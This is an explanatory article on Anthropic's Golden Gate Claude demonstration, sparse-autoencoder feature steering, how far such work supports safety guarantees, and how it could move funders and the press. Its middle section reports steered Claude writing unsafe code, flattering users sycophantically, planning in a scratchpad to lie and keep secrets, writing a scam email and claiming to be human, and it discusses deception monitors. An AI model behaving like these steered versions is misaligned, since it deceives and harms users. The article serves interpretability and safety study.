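# Golden Gate Claude and public feature-steering demonstrations as funding signals

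## Features, steering and what a safety guarantee would need

Golden Gate Claude was a modified version of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic let the public talk to it for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers had amplified the model's internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge, which made it mention the bridge in its answers to almost any question. The technique, called feature steering, comes from interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Over the next two years, other groups publicised their own steering results, while investors, philanthropic programmes and AI laboratories decided how much to spend on interpretability.

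Safety is part of the case for funding interpretability research. Many researchers hope that looking inside a model will one day support a safety guarantee, meaning a justified claim that the model will not behave in a specified dangerous way across a stated range of conditions. A demonstration like Anthropic's raises three separate questions: how far it goes towards such a guarantee, how far people believed it went, and whether that belief affected funding.

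### Why single neurons looked hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs and typically stays near zero unless the total is high enough. If every neuron tracked one concept, researchers could interpret the model by reading these numbers.

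Sometimes this works. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves, but says that such clean neurons seem rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of neurons that respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so its activity alone does not show which of the four set it off. Researchers call such neurons "polysemantic". The belief that neurons are this hard to read has since been disputed, but it led Anthropic to the method it used on Claude.

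Elhage and colleagues tested an explanation called superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. A network could therefore store far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. One of their toy networks had only two dimensions to represent five features. It kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90 per cent of the time.

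Because the feature directions are not quite perpendicular, they interfere with each other, and one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. This interference is manageable only while few features are active at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare features are natural candidates for overlapping directions, while frequent or safety-critical features may need directions that overlap less. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over from toy networks to real ones.

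### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

If superposition is roughly right, the useful unit is the feature, a direction in a model's internal activity that tends to be active when a particular concept is present in the text or image. Nobody knows these directions in advance. The general method for finding them is dictionary learning, which takes many vectors and searches for a large set of directions such that each vector is close to a sum of just a few of them.

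A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied SAEs to Pythia-70M, a small open model. Bricken and colleagues trained them on a one-layer model with 512 neurons and extracted up to 131,072 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues then trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

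In slightly simplified notation, their SAE reconstructs an activation vector like this:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector for one token, rescaled to a standard size, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. $F$ is the number of features. The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is a single number, zero or positive, for how strongly that feature is active on this token. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. The SAE computes each strength as

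$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i)$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a list of learned weights, $a_i$ is a learned constant, and ReLU turns any negative number into zero.

Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left( \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2 \right)$$

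$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ means an average over the training activations, and the double bars with a subscript 2 give a vector's length. The left-hand term is the squared distance between the true activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the strengths of the active features, each multiplied by the length of its direction, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that sum (Templeton and colleagues set it to 5). Without the length factor, the SAE could reduce this term without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match.

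Using more features improves the reconstruction but increases the penalty, so training reaches a compromise in which most feature strengths are exactly zero. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, fewer than 300 of the millions of features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent variant, JumpReLU, that uses a threshold to make features behave more like on-off switches.

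The loss has no term for meaning. After training, a person or another language model gives a feature a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" by reading the passages on which it is most active and describing what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues conceded that the loss is only a proxy for the interpretability they wanted. Because the loss also doesn't measure a feature's effect on the model's output, Bricken and colleagues could use that effect as an independent check on the feature's label.

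### Steering, with numbers

Feature steering means changing a model's output by raising or lowering a feature's strength while the model runs. In the simplest version the operator adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation vector and lets the later layers carry on from there:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative value pushes the feature down.

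Suppose an activation vector has only two entries, (2, 1), and a feature has direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The vector's component along that direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Adding five units of the feature gives (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5), and the component rises to 7. The component along a feature at right angles, with direction (0.8, −0.6), stays at 1. But a feature with direction (1, 0) overlaps with the steered one, so its component unintentionally rises from 2 to 5. A model in superposition has many small overlaps like this. They are one possible source of off-target effects, which are changes in behaviour unrelated to the steered feature's label.

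Templeton and colleagues used a variant, clamping, which fixes a feature at a chosen value whatever the input. They split the activation vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the remainder that the SAE fails to capture, set the one feature to a value $c$, and put the remainder back untouched. The result is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

so the size of the push depends on the input. If the SAE gives the feature a strength of 2 and the clamp is 7, five units go in. If the feature is absent, seven go in.

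They did this at every token, and measured the clamp in multiples of the feature's highest activity in the SAE's training data. Most experiments used values between −10 and 10 times that maximum. Interesting results usually required values beyond anything the model produces by itself, but at around 100 times the maximum, the output typically became nonsense, such as one token repeating endlessly. A later steering experiment, *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, also found the usable range narrow, and found clamping more effective than adding a fixed amount.

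### Five claims

Statements about features and steering vary a good deal in strength. Five need to stay apart:

1. Researchers have found a feature for a given concept.
2. Changing that feature changes the output as its label predicts.
3. Steering changes behaviour reliably and without other damage.
4. The features found cover what matters for safety in the model's computation.
5. Researchers can show that a dangerous behaviour is absent or blocked.

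A good example can establish claim 1 or claim 2 for one feature. Claim 3 concerns rates, so establishing it requires a sample. Claims 4 and 5 concern everything within some range, so even many successful examples are not enough to establish them.

The evidence for claim 1 is the passages that activate a feature, even weakly, and a check that the feature responds when the concept appears. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, score how well such passages fitted the label. Passages with strong activations fitted well, and those with weak activations fitted less well. The team found it harder to measure how reliably a feature responds to its concept. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that a label drawn from the strongest cases can misdescribe the typical one, and compares this to naming water "the drowning liquid".

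Claim 2 needs an intervention because, as Templeton and colleagues pointed out, a feature might track a concept perfectly and still have no effect on the model's output. They tested a "code error" feature for both activation and effect. It was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, which supports the label. When they clamped the feature high on a correct program, the model produced an error message. When they clamped it to a negative value on a faulty program, the model gave the output that the program would have had without the fault. By contrast, *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a preprint on strategic lying in games, reports that automatically labelled deception features failed both activation and steering tests. Since they failed on activation too, the labels may have been wrong from the start.

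To support claim 3, researchers would have to fix the prompts in advance, count successes and failures, compare steering with simpler methods such as rewording the prompt, and test the steered model on unrelated tasks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* did not set out to do this. Its steering results are chosen examples, and the team described one of them, in which the model rewrote faulty code, as sensitive to the details of the prompt. For seven cases in which feature steering had already succeeded, the team also built steering directions from a few example texts. These worked about as well as the features in two cases and failed in five. Because the team chose only cases where features had worked, the comparison cannot give a success rate for features.

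Reliable control over one concept does not show how many other concepts have no known feature, which is the gap between claims 3 and 4. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest SAE. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computing than training the model did. Rare concepts are the hardest to find, and they estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary with roughly a billion working features. Coverage is also hard to judge, because a missing feature does not prove that the information is missing: a model can combine related features to pick out one thing. Successful clamping does not help measure coverage, because it does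 not alter the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to explain, and so does not test what that part contains.

Claim 5 is the safety guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a demanding version, which requires a world model (a description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification (the property the system must satisfy) and a verifier that gives a quantitative assurance that the system satisfies the specification. A looser standard is the affirmative safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy in a given environment. Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched three such arguments in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, one based on interpretability, and said that none fully succeeds against the risk of sabotage by the model. In 2025 Anthropic wrote on its Alignment Science Blog that it had never prepared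 a complete affirmative case covering a model's own misaligned goals.

Even good coverage would not establish claim 5, because the argument must also hold on inputs unlike any that researchers have studied. Templeton and colleagues saw some reason for optimism because their SAEs, trained only on text, also worked on images, but they stated that their work did not show any feature to be useful for safety. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses "enumerative safety", the hope that interpretability could justify a claim that a model will stay safe in deployment, and judges it likely unachievable with current techniques. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the underlying point that interpretability may detect deception but does not certify its absence.

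Even a perfect test record falls well short of a safety guarantee. If a steered model refuses a dangerous request in each of 1,000 independent trials, the usual 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. That still allows about 3,000 failures in a million requests, and the bound holds only for requests like those in the trial, while an attacker will look for different ones.

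The later steps of the ladder do not always depend on the earlier ones. Steering directions need not come from an SAE, and a developer might block a dangerous behaviour without reading any features. Grosse's other two sketches, for example, rely on outside controls and on the incentives that training creates. Features can also be useful even when they fall well short of a guarantee. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends interpretability as one of several layers of defence, but notes that the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

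### Demonstrations as funding signals

A funding signal is a public event that changes a funder's estimate of what a line of research will yield, and so may change what the funder pays for. A careful measurement that no funder notices is therefore not a signal. Funders may also misread an event, so a demonstration can be a strong signal even when it is weak evidence of what the research will yield.

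How far an event *should* move an estimate depends on how much more likely the event was if the hopeful view is true than if it is false. Suppose a funder gives steering a 20 per cent chance of becoming a useful product, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks a striking demonstration is three times as likely if steering will succeed as if it won't. Seeing the demonstration should raise the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. The same demonstration is much weaker evidence for claim 5, since it could easily have happened whether or not interpretability ever leads to a guarantee. It is still some evidence, because a major worry before May 2024 was that SAEs would not work on large models at all, and getting them to work was a necessary step.

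The evidence a funder needs therefore depends on the funder's goal. An investor may want to know whether steering will sell, which requires a modest form of claim 3. Steering has to work often enough, and beat a well-written prompt by enough, for customers to pay for it. For a funder who wants to advance scientific understanding, claims 1 and 2 are valuable in themselves, and so is a clean negative result. A funder who wants to know whether the work will make AI safe needs progress on claims 4 and 5, or at least proof that features do some particular safety job better than the alternatives.

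Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, a brochure for business customers, could appeal to several of these interests. It describes Golden Gate Claude and then lists three areas of potential: enhanced control, improved safety and regulatory readiness. Most of the wording is conditional, but the demonstration bears directly only on control, and a reader could easily take it as support for the other two.

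### What would show that a demonstration moved money

The date of a funding decision should be checked first, because a demonstration cannot have caused a decision made before it. Companies often announce an investment weeks or months after agreeing to it, and a grant programme may open long after its staff chose the topic. A funding announcement in June 2024 would therefore prove little about whether a demonstration in May caused the decision.

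The funder's stated reasons are also evidence. An internal memo from before the decision that mentions the demonstration would be strong evidence that it influenced the funding, though outsiders rarely see one. A public explanation at the time is weaker, because investors and grantmakers also write to attract applicants and flatter the people they fund. Praise for "interpretability" in general, or a mention of the demonstration by the company that received the money, is weaker still. What a funder asks for in return can reveal more than its praise. A contract or call for proposals that specifies steering tools suggests a different motive from one that specifies tests for deception.

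Funding that follows a demonstration may have other causes. The founders' reputation might have raised the money anyway, or the funder may have backed interpretability for years. Investment in AI was also growing quickly throughout this period, which helped companies raise money without a demonstration. Where possible, it helps to compare similar teams. If the same funder paid similar sums to teams that had nothing public to show, the demonstration probably had little effect. Golden Gate Claude is harder to assess because Templeton and colleagues published their paper on 21 May 2024, in the same month as the public demonstration. A funder who cites Anthropic's work on the bridge may have had the paper in mind.

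## Golden Gate Claude, May 2024: what was done and what it showed

Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on 21 May 2024 and opened Golden Gate Claude to the public two days later. The paper contains nearly all the evidence about the bridge feature, and the demo let anyone try one of the paper's results. Templeton and colleagues studied the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic was then serving to customers.

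The team trained its three SAEs halfway through the model, on the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output. Training there took less compute than training on the neurons inside a layer, and the team expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. The residual stream also helps with concepts that the model spreads over several layers, because the parts from earlier layers add up there. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 65 per cent of the features in the largest SAE, which had 34 million, never became active, compared with 2 per cent in the smallest. That left the largest SAE with about 12 million working features.

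### Finding and checking the bridge feature

Twelve million features are too many to read through, so the team searched for particular ones with short prompts. They gave the model the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and listed the features most active on the last word. The Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The same feature ranked first for a photograph of the bridge, once the team filtered out features that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift.

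How finely an SAE divides a subject depends partly on its size. The smallest SAE had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The bridge feature is therefore one of several workable units that different SAEs might have produced, not the single place where Claude stores the bridge.

To check how well the feature matched its bridge label, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score roughly 1,000 instances in which the feature was active, from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

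The team had only a basic test of whether the feature responds when the bridge comes up, because nobody has an unbiased way of generating text about a concept. They gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and the bridge feature had the highest average activity of any feature each time. But these sentences name the bridge directly, so the test provides little evidence about how the feature responds to passing or indirect mentions.

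The team chose the bridge and three other example features because they were easy to interpret, and said that they did not represent the whole set. In a separate test of 100 features and 100 neurons picked at random, Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each one and used it to predict activity on new text. On average, the features were significantly easier to explain than the neurons. Most features also did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample from the smallest SAE, 82 per cent of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers. The bridge was therefore an unusually clear example, but the SAEs had found many other interpretable features.

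### Clamping the feature to ten times its maximum

In the paper's experiment, the team clamped the bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded activity and asked the model about its physical form. Claude normally answers that it has none because it is an AI model. In a plain-language post about the paper, Anthropic quotes the steered reply: "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself".

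This was a real test of the label because the team had named the feature from text where it was active, then steered the model on text where it was inactive. In a similar test, clamping a related feature, "transit infrastructure", to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have.

Clamping the feature at ten times its recorded maximum adds ten times that maximum on text unrelated to the bridge, and nine times where the feature is already at its maximum. The amount added is therefore almost the same whatever the user writes, which is consistent with the model bringing up the bridge everywhere.

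Such a strong push also affects neighbouring directions. The team found that features close to the bridge's direction tended to have related meanings, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. If, for example, the bridge feature and a neighbour both have directions of length one, with a dot product of 0.1, a push of 10*M* along the bridge direction raises the component along the neighbour by *M*, the most the bridge feature contributed in the recorded data.

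Templeton and colleagues suggested why steering needs such extreme values. A concept in ordinary text usually activates several related features together, but their experiments changed only one. That feature may have to make up for the missing ones to have a visible effect. If so, clamping it puts the model in an internal state unlike the one it is in when it reads about the bridge normally. The experiment shows that the feature can drive the model's output, but not how much it contributes at its normal strength.

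The paper has some evidence about features at normal strength from a different experiment, in which the team set features to zero one at a time as the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" concerned Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, his team. These are roughly the steps a person would take to reach the answer. The team called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and the same method found no interesting intermediate steps for some other prompts. Still, the experiment kept features within their natural range, so it is better evidence of how Claude ordinarily works than the bridge demonstration is.

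### Twenty-four hours in public

On 23 May, Anthropic let users of its chat website talk to the steered model by clicking a bridge logo. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), says the purpose was to let people "see the impact our interpretability work can have". When asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. The announcement does not give the clamp's strength, so the public version may not have used the paper's value of ten.

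People outside Anthropic soon published their own conversations. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, called the model "absurdly fun and weird". Its first suggestion for naming a pet pelican was Golden Gate. When he asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, the ingredients included "Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks" and a gallon of seawater, and one step called for a hot air balloon or a helicopter. A transcript by riceissa (2024), *golden gate claude, round 1*, begins with the model welcoming the user to the bridge and describing the weather there. Anthropic told users in a notice not to expect "reasonable" responses, and withdrew the model after about 24 hours.

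The public demo strengthened the evidence because users chose the prompts, whereas the researchers had selected the examples printed in the paper. Anthropic could not hide the prompts on which steering did nothing. The effect appeared on prompts about pelicans and pretzels, which made it much less likely that the printed examples had been lucky.

The public demo was not an experiment. The users' prompts were not a planned sample, and people were more likely to post funny replies than dull ones. Users also could not tell from the conversations alone how Anthropic had produced the behaviour, since a hidden instruction to act like a bridge would also have given bridge-themed answers. Anthropic said it had used no such instruction, but readers had to rely on that statement and on the paper.

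### Flattery, scams and deception

Anthropic also steered Claude with features more clearly connected to safety. The table lists some of these results, with each clamp measured in multiples of the feature's recorded maximum.

| Feature | Clamp | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 | The model has to complete a short C program | It writes a buffer overflow and fails to free memory |
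| Sycophantic praise | 5 | A user claims to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" | The model calls the user an unmatched genius; normally it explains that the saying is old |
| Secrecy | 5 | The model has a scratchpad for reasoning | It writes a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Scam emails | 10 | A user wants an email asking someone for money | The model writes a fraudulent request for $1,000,000; normally it refuses |
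| AI assistant | −2 | A user asks who the model is | It claims to be a person |

In an experiment close to a practical safety task, Templeton and colleagues told Claude to forget a word. Claude cannot do this because the word remains in the text it is processing, but it normally claims to have forgotten. The researchers noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the false reply. Clamping this feature to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. A feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect.

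Here, the researchers used features both to detect something associated with a false statement and to change the statement, with a much lower clamp than the bridge feature needed. But they already knew the reply was false, and they chose the prompt because it reliably produced a false reply. A monitor would have to identify false statements without knowing the answer, and without raising an alarm whenever a user describes a dilemma. It would also help to know whether clamping an unrelated feature equally hard could change the model's usual reply.

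Other examples show that a feature's effect can be hard to predict from its label. One feature responds to text about gender bias in professions, and the team described it as relating to awareness of that bias. A developer might turn it up to reduce bias. But with the feature at five times its maximum, the model said that a sentence about a nurse typically continues with a feminine pronoun, although by default it had offered both "she" and "he". Clamping a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum made the model alternate between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The team found this unnerving, and nothing in the label suggests the self-condemnation.

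### The paper's own caveats

Templeton and colleagues warned that the existence of a feature related to lying does not show that a model lies. They distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. Anthropic made the same point about the sycophancy feature, writing that it did not mean that Claude would be sycophantic, "but merely that it could be".

The distinction matters because a feature with an alarming label may help the model behave safely. The scam email feature activates when Claude reads a scam, and Anthropic presumed that it helps the model recognise scams and warn people about them. A model without any representation of fraud would be worse at both. When the team asked Claude how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in the refusal was a general one for harmful content, active on texts about drugs, violence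 and abuse. Removing that feature might make the model less likely to refuse.

The same caution applies to features that activate when people ask Claude about itself. Questions such as "How do you feel?" activated features for robots, ghosts, being trapped, and AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The researchers said it was unclear how Claude used these features, and pointed out that a model might use a feature for dangerous AI while explaining that its developers had trained it to be harmless.

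The three SAEs also cover little of the model. They describe one layer, and the team believed that features represented partly in later layers would remain impossible to interpret properly. The SAEs' training text included no conversations in the format Claude uses with customers. The paper also does not work out most circuits, the chains of computation through which features affect each other and the output. A more basic problem is that nobody has a correct list of Claude's features to compare the results with.

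The choice of a famous bridge hides some of these gaps, because SAEs tend to miss rare concepts. In the team's tests on elements, cities, animals and foods, the SAE with 12 million working features had roughly an even chance of including a concept that appears about once in 12 million tokens. The Golden Gate Bridge presumably appears far more often. Dangerous behaviours that people have seldom described, or that are specific to AI models, may be much rarer, so success with the bridge is no reason to expect features for them.

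*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by Robert Aizi on the forum LessWrong, raises a related doubt about coverage. Aizi took 22 features that Anthropic had listed as relevant to safety in the smallest SAE, looked for related ones in the list for the largest, and found seven. If important features appear in one SAE but not another, a safety team cannot count on the next SAE to contain the one it needs. A commenter replied that Anthropic's lists were probably incomplete, and gave an 80 per cent chance that searching the full set would turn up counterparts for at least some of the missing features. Aizi agreed that this was plausible, but only Anthropic had the data to check.

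### Is it really a bridge feature?

Aizi welcomed the paper and especially praised the code error feature. His main objection was to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature", which he thought gave "a false sense of security". He argued that, by Anthropic's own relevance scores, the text is irrelevant to the bridge most of the time the feature is active.

This is consistent with the finding that the strongest activations are nearly all about the bridge, because strong activations can be a small minority. In an invented example, a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, with a strength of 10 on 100 tokens that all concern the bridge and a strength of 0.5 on 900 that do not. The feature's name then fits every strong activation but only 10 per cent of all activations.

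One reply to Aizi accepted that researchers should not define a feature by its strongest examples, but suggested weighting each activation by its strength. In the example, tokens about the bridge contribute 1,000 of 1,450 units, so the name fits 69 per cent of the feature's total activity. Templeton and colleagues had defended the label similarly, writing that the largest activations affect behaviour most and that very weak ones probably mean little. They added that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse.

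The results on the Kobe Bryant prompt complicate this defence a little. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect on the answer, and the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity. This compares different features, so one feature's strong activations could still matter more than its weak ones. But it shows that researchers cannot ignore every weakly active feature.

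It is also unclear whether weak activity is always noise. Templeton and colleagues suggested that it could reflect lower confidence that a concept is present, a related idea, or interference between overlapping directions. It could also mean that the SAE is imperfect or that the label is slightly wrong. In a comment on Burget's *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Joseph Bloom raised a similar uncertainty about how many features ought to be active at once. The true number might be very high, or the weak features might contribute too little to the reconstruction to matter in practice.

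A commenter on *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) looked at a feature for AI causing catastrophe and found passages that activated it only weakly but were clearly about that subject. A safety monitor that ignores weak activity would miss such passages, while one that responds to it would raise many false alarms if Aizi is right about how features behave. The commenter feared that the only reasonable threshold might be any activity above zero.

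Golden Gate Claude cannot settle this dispute, because it held the feature at a very high strength, where everyone agrees that the label fits, and the objection concerns what happens near zero. The objection weakens the claim that we can tell from the feature when Claude is processing something about the bridge, which a monitor would depend on, but it does not weaken the claim that this direction can make Claude talk about the bridge.

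### Where the demonstration stands on the five claims

The paper and the demo give good evidence for claim 1, that a feature for the concept exists, if the claim is limited to cases where the feature is strongly active. They give very good evidence for claim 2, that changing the feature changes the output as its label predicts. For example, the altered model mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge while naming a pelican.

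The evidence is mixed on claim 3, that steering is reliable and does no other damage. The bridge appeared in answers to most questions, which suggests the effect was reliable. But the model also became much less useful, as Willison's pretzel example shows. Anthropic had no reason to avoid this in a demonstration meant to be strange. A company that wanted to make its assistant slightly more cautious would need to know how much steering it could apply before the answers got worse, and Anthropic did not publish such a test until October 2024.

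In its announcement, Anthropic called the clamp "a precise, surgical change", in contrast to asking the model to play a part, attaching an instruction to every input, or fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. The phrase is a fair description of what the engineers changed, since they held one feature at a chosen value and left the model's trained weights alone. But it is misleading about the effect, because readers could take "surgical" to mean that the rest of the model's behavior was unharmed, when the change spread into almost every subject a user could bring up. Anthropic warned in the same announcement that the model might behave in unexpected and "even jarring" ways.

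In the next paragraph, Anthropic said that it could already use the same techniques to change the strength of features related to dangerous code, criminal activity and deception, and that "with further research" it believed the work could help to make models safer. The paper had shown examples of such changes, but the safety benefit was a hope, and "further research" had to cover nearly everything between claim 2 and claim 5. Anthropic was more specific in its post about the paper, where it said that researchers still needed to find the circuits that features belong to and to show that safety-related features can improve safety. Many more people probably saw the demo than read either text.

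Stephen Casper, who wrote *EIS XIII* the day the paper appeared, thought Anthropic was overselling its work. He called the experiments brilliant but objected that they were chosen examples and did not show SAEs outperforming existing ways of finding and fixing faults in models. He would have preferred the team to set a list of changes in advance and then try to make them with SAEs. He also began to suspect "safety washing", meaning research whose main benefit is to make the company look safe.

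Casper had published ten predictions about the paper on 5 May, with a probability for each, and he counted three as fulfilled. Under his scoring rule, a fulfilled prediction with probability *p* earned 1 − *p* points and an unfulfilled one lost *p* points, so the total is the number fulfilled minus the sum of his probabilities. The paper scored −0.74, which means he had expected about 3.74 successes, only slightly more than the three he saw. His larger complaint was about which predictions had failed. One of them was that Anthropic would find and remove a harmful behaviour at least as well as other methods could.

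Some readers thought this undervalued the main result. One commenter pointed out that independent researchers could run many of the missing tests, but could not apply SAEs to a commercial model at this scale. That is a good argument for doing the scaling work first. But it does not address the gap Casper described, because a method can work on a large model and still be worse than simpler methods at every task that matters for safety.

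### How much should one event change a belief?

These disagreements become clearer when the two hopes about SAEs are separated. One hope is that the method scales to production models, and the other is that it will yield safety guarantees. Bayes' rule gives the effect of an event *E* on the probability of a hypothesis *H*:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,(1 - P(H))}$$

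All the probabilities below are illustrative. *E* is the success of May 2024, meaning that researchers extracted readable features from Claude 3 Sonnet and the model talked about the Golden Gate Bridge when someone turned one of them up.

Start with the hypothesis that the method scales. Suppose that a funder gave it a probability of 0.5 beforehand, thought *E* had a 0.9 chance of happening if the method scales, and gave *E* only a 0.05 chance if it does not. The new probability is

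$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.45}{0.475} \approx 0.95$$

For the hypothesis that the method will yield guarantees, suppose that the earlier probability was 0.1. The funder thinks *E* had a 0.95 chance of happening if guarantees will eventually come, and a 0.7 chance if they will not. The result is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.095}{0.725} \approx 0.13$$

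The belief that the method scales rises by 45 percentage points, and the belief that it will lead to guarantees rises by three. The event was about equally likely if either hypothesis is true (0.9 for the first and 0.95 for the second), so the difference comes from how likely it was if each is false. A working bridge feature from Claude would be very surprising if SAEs failed on large models, but not if they merely never led to a guarantee. The likelihood ratio is therefore 18 for the first hypothesis and only about 1.4 for the second.

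The different starting points matter much less. If the second hypothesis had also begun at 0.5, the event would have raised it only to about 0.58.

The two calculations suit different funders, because the first set of numbers implies that the event had a 47.5 per cent chance of happening and the second implies 72.5 per cent. Suppose a funder who holds the first set also starts at 0.1 for guarantees, thinks the method cannot yield them unless it scales, and considers the event equally likely whether or not a method that scales leads to guarantees. The probability of guarantees then rises from 0.1 to 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.475, or about 0.19. This increase is bigger because a doubter has learned that the method has overcome one obstacle. Even certainty that the method scales would raise the probability only to 0.2, since the event gives no information about the remaining obstacles.

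Further similar demonstrations would add even less evidence. After Golden Gate Claude, a model that kept mentioning the Eiffel Tower would surprise almost nobody, whether or not they expected guarantees. A harder test could provide much more. Suppose one team secretly trained a dangerous behaviour into a model, and a second team used features to find and remove it after other methods had failed. If the second team had a 0.5 chance of success when guarantees are achievable and a 0.05 chance when they are not, its success would raise the probability that guarantees are achievable from 0.1 to about 0.53.

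## How journalists reported the paper and the demo

Anthropic published its paper two days before it opened the demo, so the first press coverage responded to the paper alone. Those articles help show what people outside the field could have come to believe about the research. Several never described the steered model, so they don't suggest that the Golden Gate Bridge example dominated the news.

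### The first articles

Perrigo (2024) covered the paper for TIME on 21 May, the day it came out, under the headline *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work. A New Discovery Could Change That*. He presented the research as progress on the problem of how anyone can be sure that a system is safe without knowing how it works. VentureBeat's report, published the same day, focused more on the odd behaviour. It called the manipulation of features "a little like AI mind control" and mentioned the bridge in a sub-heading.

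Kevin Roose wrote about the paper for The New York Times, and the Deccan Herald and Malaysia's The Star ran syndicated versions. The Star's headline, *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (2024), is much more modest than TIME's. The Star dated its copy 23 May, and Malaysia is 15 hours ahead of San Francisco, so Roose almost certainly wrote the article before the demo opened.

Also on 23 May 2024, AIwire ran the bolder headline *Anthropic Breaks Open the Black Box*. Anthropic had used the same metaphor more carefully in its announcement of the paper, writing that opening the black box "doesn't necessarily help" because researchers find a long list of numbers without a clear meaning.

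Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) followed on 24 May. The headline echoes the title of Anthropic's announcement, "Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model", though the article refers only to "portions" of the mind. The demo was public by then, but Axios did not mention it. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* is undated but must have come after Roose's article, which it quotes. Gizmodo also covered the paper and quoted from Wired writer Steven Levy's interview with Anthropic's team.

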